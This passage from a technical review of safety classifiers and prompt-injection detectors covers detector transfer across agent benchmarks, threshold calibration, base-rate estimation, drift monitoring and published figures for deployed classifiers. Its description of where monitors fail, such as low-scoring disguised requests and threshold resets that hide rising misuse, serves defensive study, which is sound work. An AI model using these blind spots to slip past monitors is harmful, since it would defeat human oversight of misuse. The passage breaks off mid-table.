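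Hiding some tool names at random during training largely solves this. When the researchers hid 20% of the names, the neural network's false positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% regardless of how many tools were unknown. Its AUROC when every tool was unknown rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its performance on familiar tools did not get worse.

Thresholds also failed for a detector without this defect. It converts the full text of each step, including the tool's name, into numbers that represent its meaning, so it handles a new tool name like any other text. Its AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959 when the researchers held out a domain. But the old threshold was too low in three domains, where the FPR rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%, and too high in banking and e-mail, where recall dropped to 34.5% and 62.0%.

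An operator in a new domain may have plenty of traffic but no labels for it. Abbasi and colleagues therefore used 200 unlabelled sessions from the held-out domain to set the threshold at the level that reproduced the detector's original flag rate. For the detector with tool counts, this cut the average FPR from 50–72% to 22–31%, still above the original 19%. For the neural network, recall at a 2% attack rate fell to 12–27%. Its AUROC in new domains was only 0.639 to 0.736, and moving the threshold does not change how a detector ranks sessions, so a threshold high enough to limit the flags also excluded most attacks.

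### From one agent benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents working with e-mail, travel, banking and chat tools. They used recordings of 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless sessions from five commercial models. None of the trained detectors did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520. The detector with tool counts flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its flags did not help distinguish the two.

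Hijacks in AgentDojo are not inherently hard to detect. When the researchers trained the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on different tasks from it, the AUROCs were between 0.741 and 0.996. The highest was from another detector, which scores a session by the words and word pairs in its full text. That detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift with no false alarms, but when it was trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.520 and it flagged nothing.

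That detector had probably learned patterns that came from how each benchmark was made. AgentDrift generated each category of session from its own template, which left traces in the wording. The string "2026", for example, occurs in 74.2% of ordinary harmless training sessions but only 4.6% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack strings occurs in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless one, so a rule that searches for those strings has an AUROC of 0.998. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, their tasks and their definition of a successful attack, and the study's results cannot show which difference lowered the detector's performance most.

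AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that was not trained on either benchmark, was the only detector that transferred. It prompts a general-purpose language model with the user's request and the agent's actions so far to judge whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. The prompt excludes tool outputs, and therefore the attack strings. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Comparing actions with the user's request probably transfers better than recognising a benchmark's wording, but the experiment doesn't prove that this explains the result. The scores may be too high, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo.

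With Llama as the judge, the monitor's released rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 9.6%. The rule flags a session if the judge objects to any single step, so every extra step in a harmless session is another chance of a false alarm. With Claude as the judge, the monitor flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo, for a precision of 32%, but 31.3% on AgentDrift, for a precision of 5.4%. Some of the false alarms on AgentDojo came from the rule for unusable output, which flagged any step that Claude refused to judge. Without the refusals, the false positive rate there would have been 2.8%.

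AgentDrift is an unusually harsh test because its domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out groups of tasks within AgentDojo, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour-only one. They planned many of the analyses after seeing related results, but they registered their predictions for the monitor analyses in advance.

### Holding out whole datasets

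Developers often pool many public datasets and test on a random part of the pool, so examples from every dataset appear in both training and testing. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates a detector's scores. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, collected 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. He merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, then trained a linear probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

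A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with held-out datasets. The AUROC also dropped on newer models than those in the jailbreak study, from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma 3 27B and from 0.998 to 0.829 on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 (2026).

Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained on the model's activations identified the right dataset 89.1% of the time. Dataset recognition may not be the whole explanation, because removing 14 features that seemed tied to particular datasets hardly changed the results. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data, and none raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points.

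At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe's recall was 98.9% on the InjecAgent dataset, 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, although AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. Results also depended on the model, and a probe on the smallest Qwen caught none of the InjecAgent prompts. Across the five harmless datasets, the FPR ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on Enron e-mails. Dolly is some of the easiest harmless traffic a developer could calibrate on, and Tehabsim and colleagues used it to set the thresholds that failed on real users.

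The threshold that maximized F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Part of this variation comes from differences in base rate, which affects F1. On BIPIA, where 95% of the prompts are malicious, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.98, so a best threshold of 0.01 is unsurprising. But the best threshold was also 0.01 on a dataset with 37% malicious prompts, and it was 0.73 on one with 50%. That difference in base rate is too small to explain the gap in thresholds, so the scores themselves must have shifted.

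An AUROC pooled over all the datasets does not distinguish such shifts from poor ranking within a dataset. If every score on one dataset falls by the same amount, its attacks may score below another dataset's harmless prompts, which lowers the pooled AUROC even though the ranking within each dataset is unchanged. Fomin also calculated the AUROC within each of the six datasets that contain both classes. It ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on safeguard, so the probe ranked prompts well in some unfamiliar datasets and poorly in others.

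### Probes and released guardrails

Fomin compared the probe with PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, off-the-shelf guardrail classifiers from Meta that read only text, and with Llama 3.1 8B as a prompted judge. To make the comparison fair, he adjusted the probe's threshold to match each competitor's FPR on the harmless datasets. The table gives recall by type of attack.

| FPR | Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreak | Indirect injection | Extraction |
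|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | LlamaGuard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Prompted judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At matched FPRs, PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe caught 20.5%, although the paper's summary says the probe leads all three competitors on these attacks. PromptGuard 2 also led on jailbreaks and extraction. The probe did beat LlamaGuard and the prompted judge on indirect injection by wide margins. On attacks delivered through an agent's tools, the probe caught 87.9% at an FPR of 3.0%, while Meta's two classifiers could not process the tool descriptions.

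The comparison at an FPR of 0.4% is the most relevant for misuse classifiers, because operators often need an FPR around that level or lower. When the FPR drops from 3.0% to 0.4%, the probe's recall falls from 54.1% to 11.5% on extraction attacks and from 87.9% to 24.3% on attacks through tools. The guardrails may also have had an advantage, because the probe never trained on the dataset in question, while the comparison does not rule out that the released guardrails had trained on some of these public datasets.

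Other off-the-shelf detectors had even less balanced results. One from ProtectAI had an FPR of 4.2% and caught none of the plainly harmful requests. Another, from Deepset, caught almost everything but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Rewording the prompted judge's instructions changed its recall on indirect injection from 11% to 93%, and its FPR from 1.4% to 18.9%. When instructed to act as a security analyst, the wording with the highest recall, the judge flagged 91.1% of the harmless e-mails in BIPIA.

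### Is the fault in the ranking or the threshold?

In all three studies, a threshold chosen on one source of data gave a very different FPR on another, even for detectors with a high AUROC. Recall varied so much between kinds of attack that the average was a poor estimate for most of them. All three studies also found that the choice of test data can matter more than the choice of detector, since the best detector on one dataset was sometimes among the worst on another.

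The studies disagree about whether the main fault lies in the threshold or in how the detectors rank traffic, largely because they changed different things. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the harmless prompts, and much of the problem was that the old threshold no longer suited the scores. Recalibrating on new prompts restored the FPR, but the detectors still missed attacks that scored just below the new threshold. Abbasi and colleagues found problems with both the threshold and the ranking. Unknown tools shifted all the scores and also made the ranking worse, while on AgentDojo the trained detectors ranked traffic too poorly for a new threshold to help. Fomin emphasises the loss of ranking, but the best thresholds in his experiments varied widely, which suggests that shifted scores also contributed.

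Because of this difference, an operator should first try resetting the threshold, which takes little time and needs only harmless examples from local traffic. The operator then has to measure recall separately for each kind of attack. If recall is still low at an acceptable FPR, the detector needs different training data or a different design, because further threshold changes will only exchange missed attacks for false alarms.

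None of the studies used reliably labelled traffic from a commercial service, and none tested the classifiers that companies use against biological weapons or cyberattacks. Attacks were common in all the test sets, so the precision at realistic base rates is calculated rather than observed. Apart from one experiment by Abbasi and colleagues with a feature that attackers control, none tested detectors against people who adapt to them. The studies of jailbreaks and hijacked agents also had too few harmless examples to measure very low FPRs. For example, a detector with an FPR of 0.1% would be expected to raise only 0.5 false alarms on the 500 prompts from ToxicChat.

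## Detecting a change in traffic and resetting the threshold

Researchers who test a detector on new data know which inputs are attacks, but an operator whose live traffic has changed has only the scores, the flags and whatever labels reviewers have time to add. Without labels, the operator can see that scores have changed but usually can't tell why. Labeling a hundred flagged exchanges can often show whether misuse or harmless traffic caused the change. Measuring recall takes thousands of labels, and far more when misuse is very rare.

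### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

Every flag is either correct or a false alarm, so

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR = FPR + base rate × (recall − FPR).

Taking recall and the FPR from testing, the operator can solve for the base rate:

base rate = (flag rate − FPR)/(recall − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

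When misuse is rare, the estimated base rate is sensitive to errors in the FPR, because the formula subtracts the FPR from a flag rate that is nearly equal to it. With a flag rate of 0.15% and a recall of 46.4%, the estimate is about 1 in 930 if the FPR is 0.10%, about 1 in 4,600 if it is 0.14%, and zero if it is 0.15%. Any higher FPR gives a negative base rate, which shows that the test figures do not fit the current traffic. An error in recall has less effect, since halving the assumed recall only about doubles the estimate.

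In an example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people known not to have HIV, one of whom tested positive.

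By the same variance formula, if an operator measured an FPR of 0.1% on 10,000 harmless exchanges, the estimated base rate of 1 in 930 would have a standard error of about 63% of its value. Reducing that to 10% would take about 400,000 harmless exchanges. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it would take more than four billion, all resembling current traffic. If recall is right, the flag rate gives a firm upper limit on the base rate. Even if every flag were correct, the base rate could not exceed 0.15%/46.4%, or about 1 in 310.

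### Choosing which exchanges to label

Reviewers could instead label a random sample and count the misuse. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, they would need 30 million labels to find 300 cases, enough for a standard error of about 6%. Social networks have the same difficulty with banned content. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) describes violation rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so low that on many days reviewers find no violations, even in a carefully chosen sample. The network therefore reports an upper bound on the rate. If reviewers find no misuse in 10,000 random labels, the equivalent bound is about 1 in 2,700, which is 37 times a true rate of 1 in 100,000.

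Reviewers find more misuse if they label high-scoring exchanges more often. They then weight each labeled exchange by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. The table applies this method to a million exchanges at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, using the example classifier with a d' of 3.

| Score | Exchanges | Misuse among them | Share labelled | Labels | Misuse found, on average | Each case counts as |
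|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.09 | 1,460 | 464 | All | 1,460 | 464 | 1 |
| 1.50 to 3.09 | 66,200 | 469 | 1 in 20 | 3,310 | 23 | 20 |
| Below 1.50 | 932,300 | 67 | 1 in 200 | 4,660 | 0.3 | 200 |

These roughly 9,400 labels give an estimate of the number of misuse cases, which is actually 1,000, with a standard error of about 150. Random sampling would need about 43,000 labels to reach the same standard error. The sample also gives an estimate of recall (464 divided by the estimated total). The design is weakest in the bottom row, where scores are below 1.50. About seven samples in ten will contain no misuse from that band, and the rest will contain a case or two, each adding 200 to the estimated total. If attackers learn to disguise their requests well enough to score in that band, this design will be slow to reveal it.

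Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a more refined version that divides the data into groups and favours suspicious items within each group. On a set of handwritten digits, its squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On a breast-cancer dataset, favouring suspicious items without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling, because the score was a poor guide to where the errors were. Adding the groups made the method better than random sampling. The gains varied widely, and the lowest error rate in the six datasets was 0.44%, far above the likely base rate of serious misuse.

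A language model can label content when human reviewers cannot keep up. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a content platform that has used this method every day for over a year to measure the share of views going to banned content. The platform samples risky and widely viewed items more heavily and checks the model's labels against a trusted set. Absolute rates are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the method works for very rare violations.

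Labelling errors also need correcting. If a reviewer or model wrongly marks one harmless exchange in 1,000 as misuse, a random sample at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 will contain about 100 false cases for every real one, so someone should check every positive label again. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of alarms from industrial machinery, uses the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct for reviewers' mistakes, with a different error rate for each group of recordings. In the study's blind test on the hardest recordings, reviewers' false-positive rate was 57.9%. Flagged exchanges are also hard to label. Suppose reviewers mark 40% of flags as misuse and recognise 90% of real cases. If they wrongly mark 15% of the harmless flags as misuse, true precision is 33%. If they wrongly mark 30%, it is 17%.

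### Correcting scores for a new base rate

When a classifier's score is a probability of misuse, it depends on the base rate in the training data. Bayes' rule gives the correction for a base-rate shift:

new odds of misuse = old odds × (odds of misuse in live traffic/odds of misuse in training data).

A classifier trained on equal numbers of misuse and harmless examples might give an exchange a 90% probability of misuse, or odds of 9 to 1. Corrected for a live base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds are 9 to 999 and the probability is 0.9%. The correction multiplies every exchange's odds by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and an operator with a fixed false-positive budget does not need it.

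If the new base rate is unknown, the operator can estimate it from the scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe a method for this in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). It starts with the training base rate as its estimate, corrects every probability for that estimate, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate settles. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on two equally common classes and applied it to data in which one class made up 10%. The method estimated that share at 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for an older method based on error rates. Correcting the network's outputs with the new method's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when using the true share.

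An overestimate of 4.7 percentage points does little harm when the true share is 10%, but with misuse at 0.1%, an error a tenth as large would still be almost five times the base rate. The method needs accurate probabilities, and temperature scaling, a common way of adjusting them, can leave their average systematically wrong. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proposes adjustments that also correct the average. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), combining the method with these adjustments performs best in practice, though the classifier must also be reasonably accurate.

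The method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) doesn't need accurate probabilities, because it uses only the classifier's decisions and its measured error rates. With two classes, its equations reduce to the Rogan-Gladen formula. The paper also shows that, in a pure base-rate shift, the mix of decisions changes only if the base rate does, so a change in the flag rate is evidence that the rate of misuse has changed.

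All these methods assume that only the base rate changes and that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Lipton and colleagues justify this for medicine by pointing out that a disease causes much the same symptoms whether it is rare or common. The assumption is less justified for an AI service. If a drug company's chemists start using the service and the FPR rises to 0.48%, the formula with the old FPR gives a base rate of about 1 in 110, although the true rate is still 1 in 1,000. If people misusing the service instead find wordings that score 0.5 lower, the estimate falls to about 1 in 1,700, although there is as much misuse as before.

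### Testing for drift

Statistical tests for drift check for any change in the scores, without assuming that only the base rate can change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied one such test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, to four classifiers of harmful content, using a window of 100 prompts.

1. Save the first 100 scores as a fixed reference.
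2. Keep a window of the latest 100 scores, adding each new score and dropping the oldest.
3. For every possible score, find the share of the window at or below it and the share of the reference at or below it. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 95% of the reference but only 60% of the window lies below 0.2, for example, the statistic is at least 0.35.
4. Raise an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold.

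Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

Each test stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. There were 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes, with 20 random repetitions of each combination. In 694 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised its alarm after the change and raised none on a matching unchanged stream. With the smaller window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The other 106 runs failed because the monitor raised an alarm too early, on the unchanged stream, or both, not because it missed the change.

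False alarms occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. Each stream was only 500 prompts long, so a service with a million exchanges a day would handle the equivalent of 2,000 streams and have about 40 false alarms a day even at the 2% rate. The rate also depends heavily on the traffic used to set the threshold. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

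Leong cautions that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. The traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in a single step, which is unlikely to happen in a real service. One of the five changes hid harmful passages inside long innocent texts, but the software cut every text to 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples, this left the classifiers with only innocent text, so the monitor was detecting the padding.

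A KS test is good at detecting changes in harmless traffic but has little chance of detecting a rise in rare misuse. In the running example, the cumulative score distributions of the two classes differ by at most 0.87, so a rise in the base rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 moves the KS statistic by at most 0.00099 × 0.87, or about 0.0009. With windows of 100, chance alone produces a statistic above 0.19 in about 5% of comparisons. The reference and the window would each need about five million exchanges to bring that chance level down to 0.0009. If all harmless scores rise by 0.5, the statistic is about 0.20, which is easy to detect with a window of 200.

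Counting flags is much more sensitive to misuse, because misuse is concentrated at high scores. The same hundredfold rise in misuse increases the flags per million exchanges from about 1,005 to 1,463, and this increase is roughly 14 times the usual random variation. But a rise in the FPR from 0.10% to 0.146% would produce almost the same count. A doubling of misuse, from 1 to 2 in 100,000, would add only about five flags per million, too few to distinguish from random variation.

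Tests that accumulate evidence over a long period can detect smaller changes. In Leong's simulation, the KS test detected a new source of prompts 80% of the time when that source supplied 20% of the traffic. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small excesses until the total passes a limit, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts. A 4% share is still 4,000 times a base rate of 1 in 100,000. It is also unclear how the cumulative-sum test behaves on mixed traffic, because it raised false alarms on every stream in one run and on only 6.6% of streams in another that was supposed to be the same.

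### Adapting after an alarm

Leong also tested a way to respond to an alarm automatically, without new labels, using conformal prediction. The classifier returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single decision, and abstains if the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless" or neither. The set includes each label whose probability exceeds a cut-off, which is chosen so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time on traffic like the calibration data. After an alarm, the system recalculates the cut-off, giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. It finds the weights by training a small model to distinguish old traffic from new using the classifier's internal activations.

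This worked poorly for three of the four classifiers. The activations contained so many numbers that the small model could separate old and new traffic perfectly. Every calibration example therefore got the same minimum weight, so reweighting barely changed the calibration set. On paraphrased requests, the share of Llama Guard's sets containing the true label fell from 89% to 17.5%, and the adaptation raised it by only 1.5 percentage points. For the fourth classifier, DeBERTa, the adaptation raised this share from 39.5% to 78.5%.

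Compressing the activations to 32 numbers helped, raising Llama Guard's share on real jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%. However, all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the test changed both the wording and the class. Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained. A classifier can easily reach 90% by abstaining on almost everything, but the operator would still have to decide what to do with those exchanges.

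### Repairing a classifier with a few hundred labels

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use labels to correct an existing classifier without retraining it. They train two probes on the classifier's internal activations. One estimates the probability that an exchange the classifier passed was misuse, and the other estimates the probability that a flagged exchange was a false alarm. If the estimated probability of an error is above 50%, the system reverses the classifier's decision.

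This raised agreement with a written policy in all six combinations of three classifiers and two datasets, by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points. The probes caught 29% to 81% of the harmful exchanges that the classifiers had missed. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the labels for both training and scoring, so the probes learned the model's interpretation of the policy, including where it differed from people's. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the corrected decisions against human labels instead, agreement rose in four combinations and fell in two, most sharply for WildGuard, from 98.7% to 95.7%.

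The corrected classifiers also wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 8.8% of harmless exchanges, at least 26 times a false-positive budget of 0.1%. A stricter rule for reversing decisions might help, but the published gains come with false-positive rates that few chatbot operators would accept. The method requires access to the classifier's activations. Probes that used only the classifier's confidence score caught 22% of Llama Guard's misses on one dataset, compared with 70% for the full method.

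The probes also serve as a drift monitor, which raises an alarm when they flag unusually many decisions as doubtful. In tests with Llama Guard, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added exchanges from one of ten harm categories that the probes had not been trained on, repeating each campaign ten times. The monitor detected all 100 campaigns, typically when the added exchanges made up 11.5% of traffic, by which point about 420 of them would have arrived. A KS test on the scores also detected all 100, typically at 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on 90 clean streams, compared with 14 for the probes. The KS test therefore seems at least as attractive for monitoring, though it doesn't identify individual decisions to repair.

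After an alarm, reviewers label 300 exchanges to retrain the probes and another 300 to test the result. The repair passes if, compared with before the change, recall has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the FPR has risen by no more than 5. If it fails, reviewers add training labels 300 at a time, up to a total of 1,200. If it still fails, the operator retrains the classifier itself. In the experiment, 79 of 100 repairs passed within this limit. Repairs used a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500.

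Recall improved in 44 of those 79 repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, with a median gain of 1.4 points. The standard error of each recall measurement was 3 to 7 points, so passing depended partly on chance. In the one case where Sandoval and Topcu went as far as retraining the classifier, the probes judged inadequate passed on a larger test set.

The label budget is also realistic only where harmful exchanges are common. One test set of 300 labels contained 47 harmful exchanges. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 300 would usually contain none, so an operator would have to sample by classifier score and accept a much less certain estimate of recall. An operator who limits the FPR to 0.1% also could not accept a 5-point rise, which is 50 times that limit.

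### When resetting the threshold hides misuse

Operators often reset a threshold to restore the old flag rate, as Abbasi and colleagues did with 200 unlabelled sessions. This is sensible when harmless traffic has changed, but if misuse has increased, it raises the threshold at the wrong time, as a fixed number of review places does. Suppose the base rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which increases the example classifier's flag rate from 0.15% to 0.56%. The operator assumes harmless traffic caused the increase and raises the threshold until the flag rate is back to 0.15%.

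| | Before the rise | After the rise, old threshold | After the rise, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3.09 | 3.09 | 4.06 |
| Flags per million | 1,460 | 5,630 | 1,460 |
| Recall | 46% | 46% | 14% |
| Misuse missed per million | 536 | 5,360 | 8,560 |
| Precision | 32% | 82% | 98% |

The flag rate is the same in the first and last columns, but the classifier now misses 16 times as much misuse. Labelling 100 flags before moving the threshold would have prevented the mistake. About 82 of them would have been misuse, compared with about eight if a change in harmless traffic had caused the same increase in flags.

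A drift monitor can hide a rise in the same way if the operator keeps updating its reference, the traffic it treats as normal. After each successful repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the new campaign to their monitor's reference. In one of their five sequences of campaigns, the reference was 54% attack material after four repairs, and the fifth campaign, fraud, raised no alarm. In another, the fourth campaign went undetected. Without an alarm there is no review, so an operator would have no labels for estimating how much harm got through.

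An operator can reset a threshold without this risk by having reviewers label a random sample of new traffic from the highest score down. For an FPR of 0.1% and a sample of 100,000 exchanges, they stop at the hundredth harmless exchange, and its score becomes the threshold. This takes about 146 labels at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 560 at 1 in 100, but the threshold is the same because misuse doesn't count towards the hundred. The operator can also use these labels to calculate precision at that threshold, but measuring recall still requires labels from lower scores. If reviewers mistake disguised misuse for harmless requests, they will reach the hundredth too soon and set the threshold too high.

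## What developers report from deployed classifiers

Measuring precision requires classifier scores, live traffic and reviewers' labels. For commercial AI services, only the developer has all three, so outsiders depend on what it publishes. Most published figures are flag rates from live traffic or recall on test sets, and neither shows what share of flags are correct.

### Anthropic's system of January 2025

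*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the system that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. To generate training data, the researchers gave a constitution, Anthropic's written rules on what to block and allow, to a language model that does not refuse harmful requests. The model wrote harmful and harmless requests and answers for each rule, and the researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised these to add variety. They collected more harmless examples from outside contractors instead of users, so the training data may have differed from the traffic the classifiers would screen.

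One classifier checks the request. The other scores the response after every token, estimating whether the complete response will be harmful, and ends the response as soon as the score passes a threshold. Because a single score above the threshold stops the response, a long harmless response has more chances to trigger a false alarm than a short one.

The published results come from two versions of the system. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and tested them automatically. With these, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system used 23.7% more computing power.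 No single version achieved both the red-teaming result and the 0.38-point increase, so combining them would be a mistake.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points would be 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true rise could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points from sampling error alone. The rise also excludes flags on requests that the model would have refused anyway, so it is not quite a flag rate, although Cunningham and colleagues cite it as one.

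### The cascade of January 2026

In the newer system, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's log odds of harm plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives log odds of 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives −3 (5%), the final score is −0.25 (44%).

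The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word in a harmless answer is less likely to trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues combined it with a language model because the two make more independent errors than two language models do. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so the result shows that the combination should miss fewer attacks, but not that it will raise fewer false alarms. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

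From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the second stage flags about 0.9% of the exchanges escalated to it.

Suppose that 10 of the million exchanges are misuse and the probe escalates all of them. The base rate among the 55,000 escalated exchanges is then 1 in 5,500, about 18 times the original 1 in 100,000. If the second stage refuses all 10, it also refuses 490 harmless exchanges. The cascade raises the odds that an exchange is misuse about 2,000-fold, from 1:99,999 in all traffic to 1:49 among refusals, but 98% of its refusals are still false alarms. That share would be higher if the probe missed some of the misuse.

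### How a flag rate limits precision

In the example, the flag rate is 0.05%, the FPR is 0.049% and precision is 2%. When misuse is this rare, the flag rate roughly matches how often harmless users lose an answer, but it is little help in estimating precision without the base rate.

With a base rate, the flag rate sets an upper limit on precision. Correct flags make up a share of all traffic equal to the base rate times recall. Dividing by the flag rate gives

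precision = (base rate × recall)/flag rate ≤ base rate/flag rate,

because recall cannot exceed 100%. If misuse is 1 in 100,000 and the flag rate is 0.05%, precision is at most 2%. The limit holds for any classifier at any threshold, provided the base rate and the flag rate count the same unit in the same traffic. It also works in reverse: half of the flags can be correct only if at least 1 exchange in 4,000 is misuse.

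Cunningham and colleagues give production refusal rates for four systems, from which the limits follow.

| System | Refused in production | Highest precision if misuse is 1 in 100,000 | Highest precision if misuse is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 0.073% | 1.4% | 14% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2.6% | 26% |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 2.8% | 28% |
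| Cascade of probe and language model | 0.050% | 2.0% | 20% |

The paper's summary contrasts a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but most of that drop is already present in the first row, where a system with the same two-classifier design as the 2025 system has a rate of 0.073%. The final system refuses more than the two that preceded it. Its clearer advantages are its better red-teaming results and its computing overhead, which is 3.5% of the first system's.

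The first two systems refused a smaller share of requests in production than on WildChat, where their thresholds gave a refusal rate of 0.1%. Anthropic's users evidently send fewer high-scoring requests than WildChat's users. The opposite happened to the jailbreak detectors calibrated on tidy instructions from Dolly, which flagged far more real prompts than intended. Anthropic's users got fewer false alarms than the calibration figure implied, but a lower threshold would have caught more misuse while keeping the refusal rate within 0.1%.

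Flag rates for different kinds of misuse are hard to compare because the base rates differ. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that its limits on using Claude Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That is lower than any rate in the table, but developing language models is ordinary work in the software industry and may well make up more than 0.03% of requests. In that case, the formula sets no useful limit on precision, which could be high.

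Fable 5 at first applied those limits without notice to users. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible and warned that false positives might increase. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden version and may be too low for the visible one.

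Even an accurate flag rate covers only the traffic that the classifiers screen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges there. If a tenth of all misuse goes through unscreened channels, a classifier with 90% recall on screened traffic catches only 81% of all misuse.

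### Recall figures from OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor. Fast classifiers flag conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a language model trained to apply OpenAI's policy determines which responses to block. Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, also have classifiers that read their activations. If these detect that a harmful answer may be coming, the system pauses the response while the language model checks it.

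OpenAI measured the monitor's recall on a deliberately difficult test set.

| | Recall on prompts | Recall on responses | Recall overall |
|---|---|---|---|
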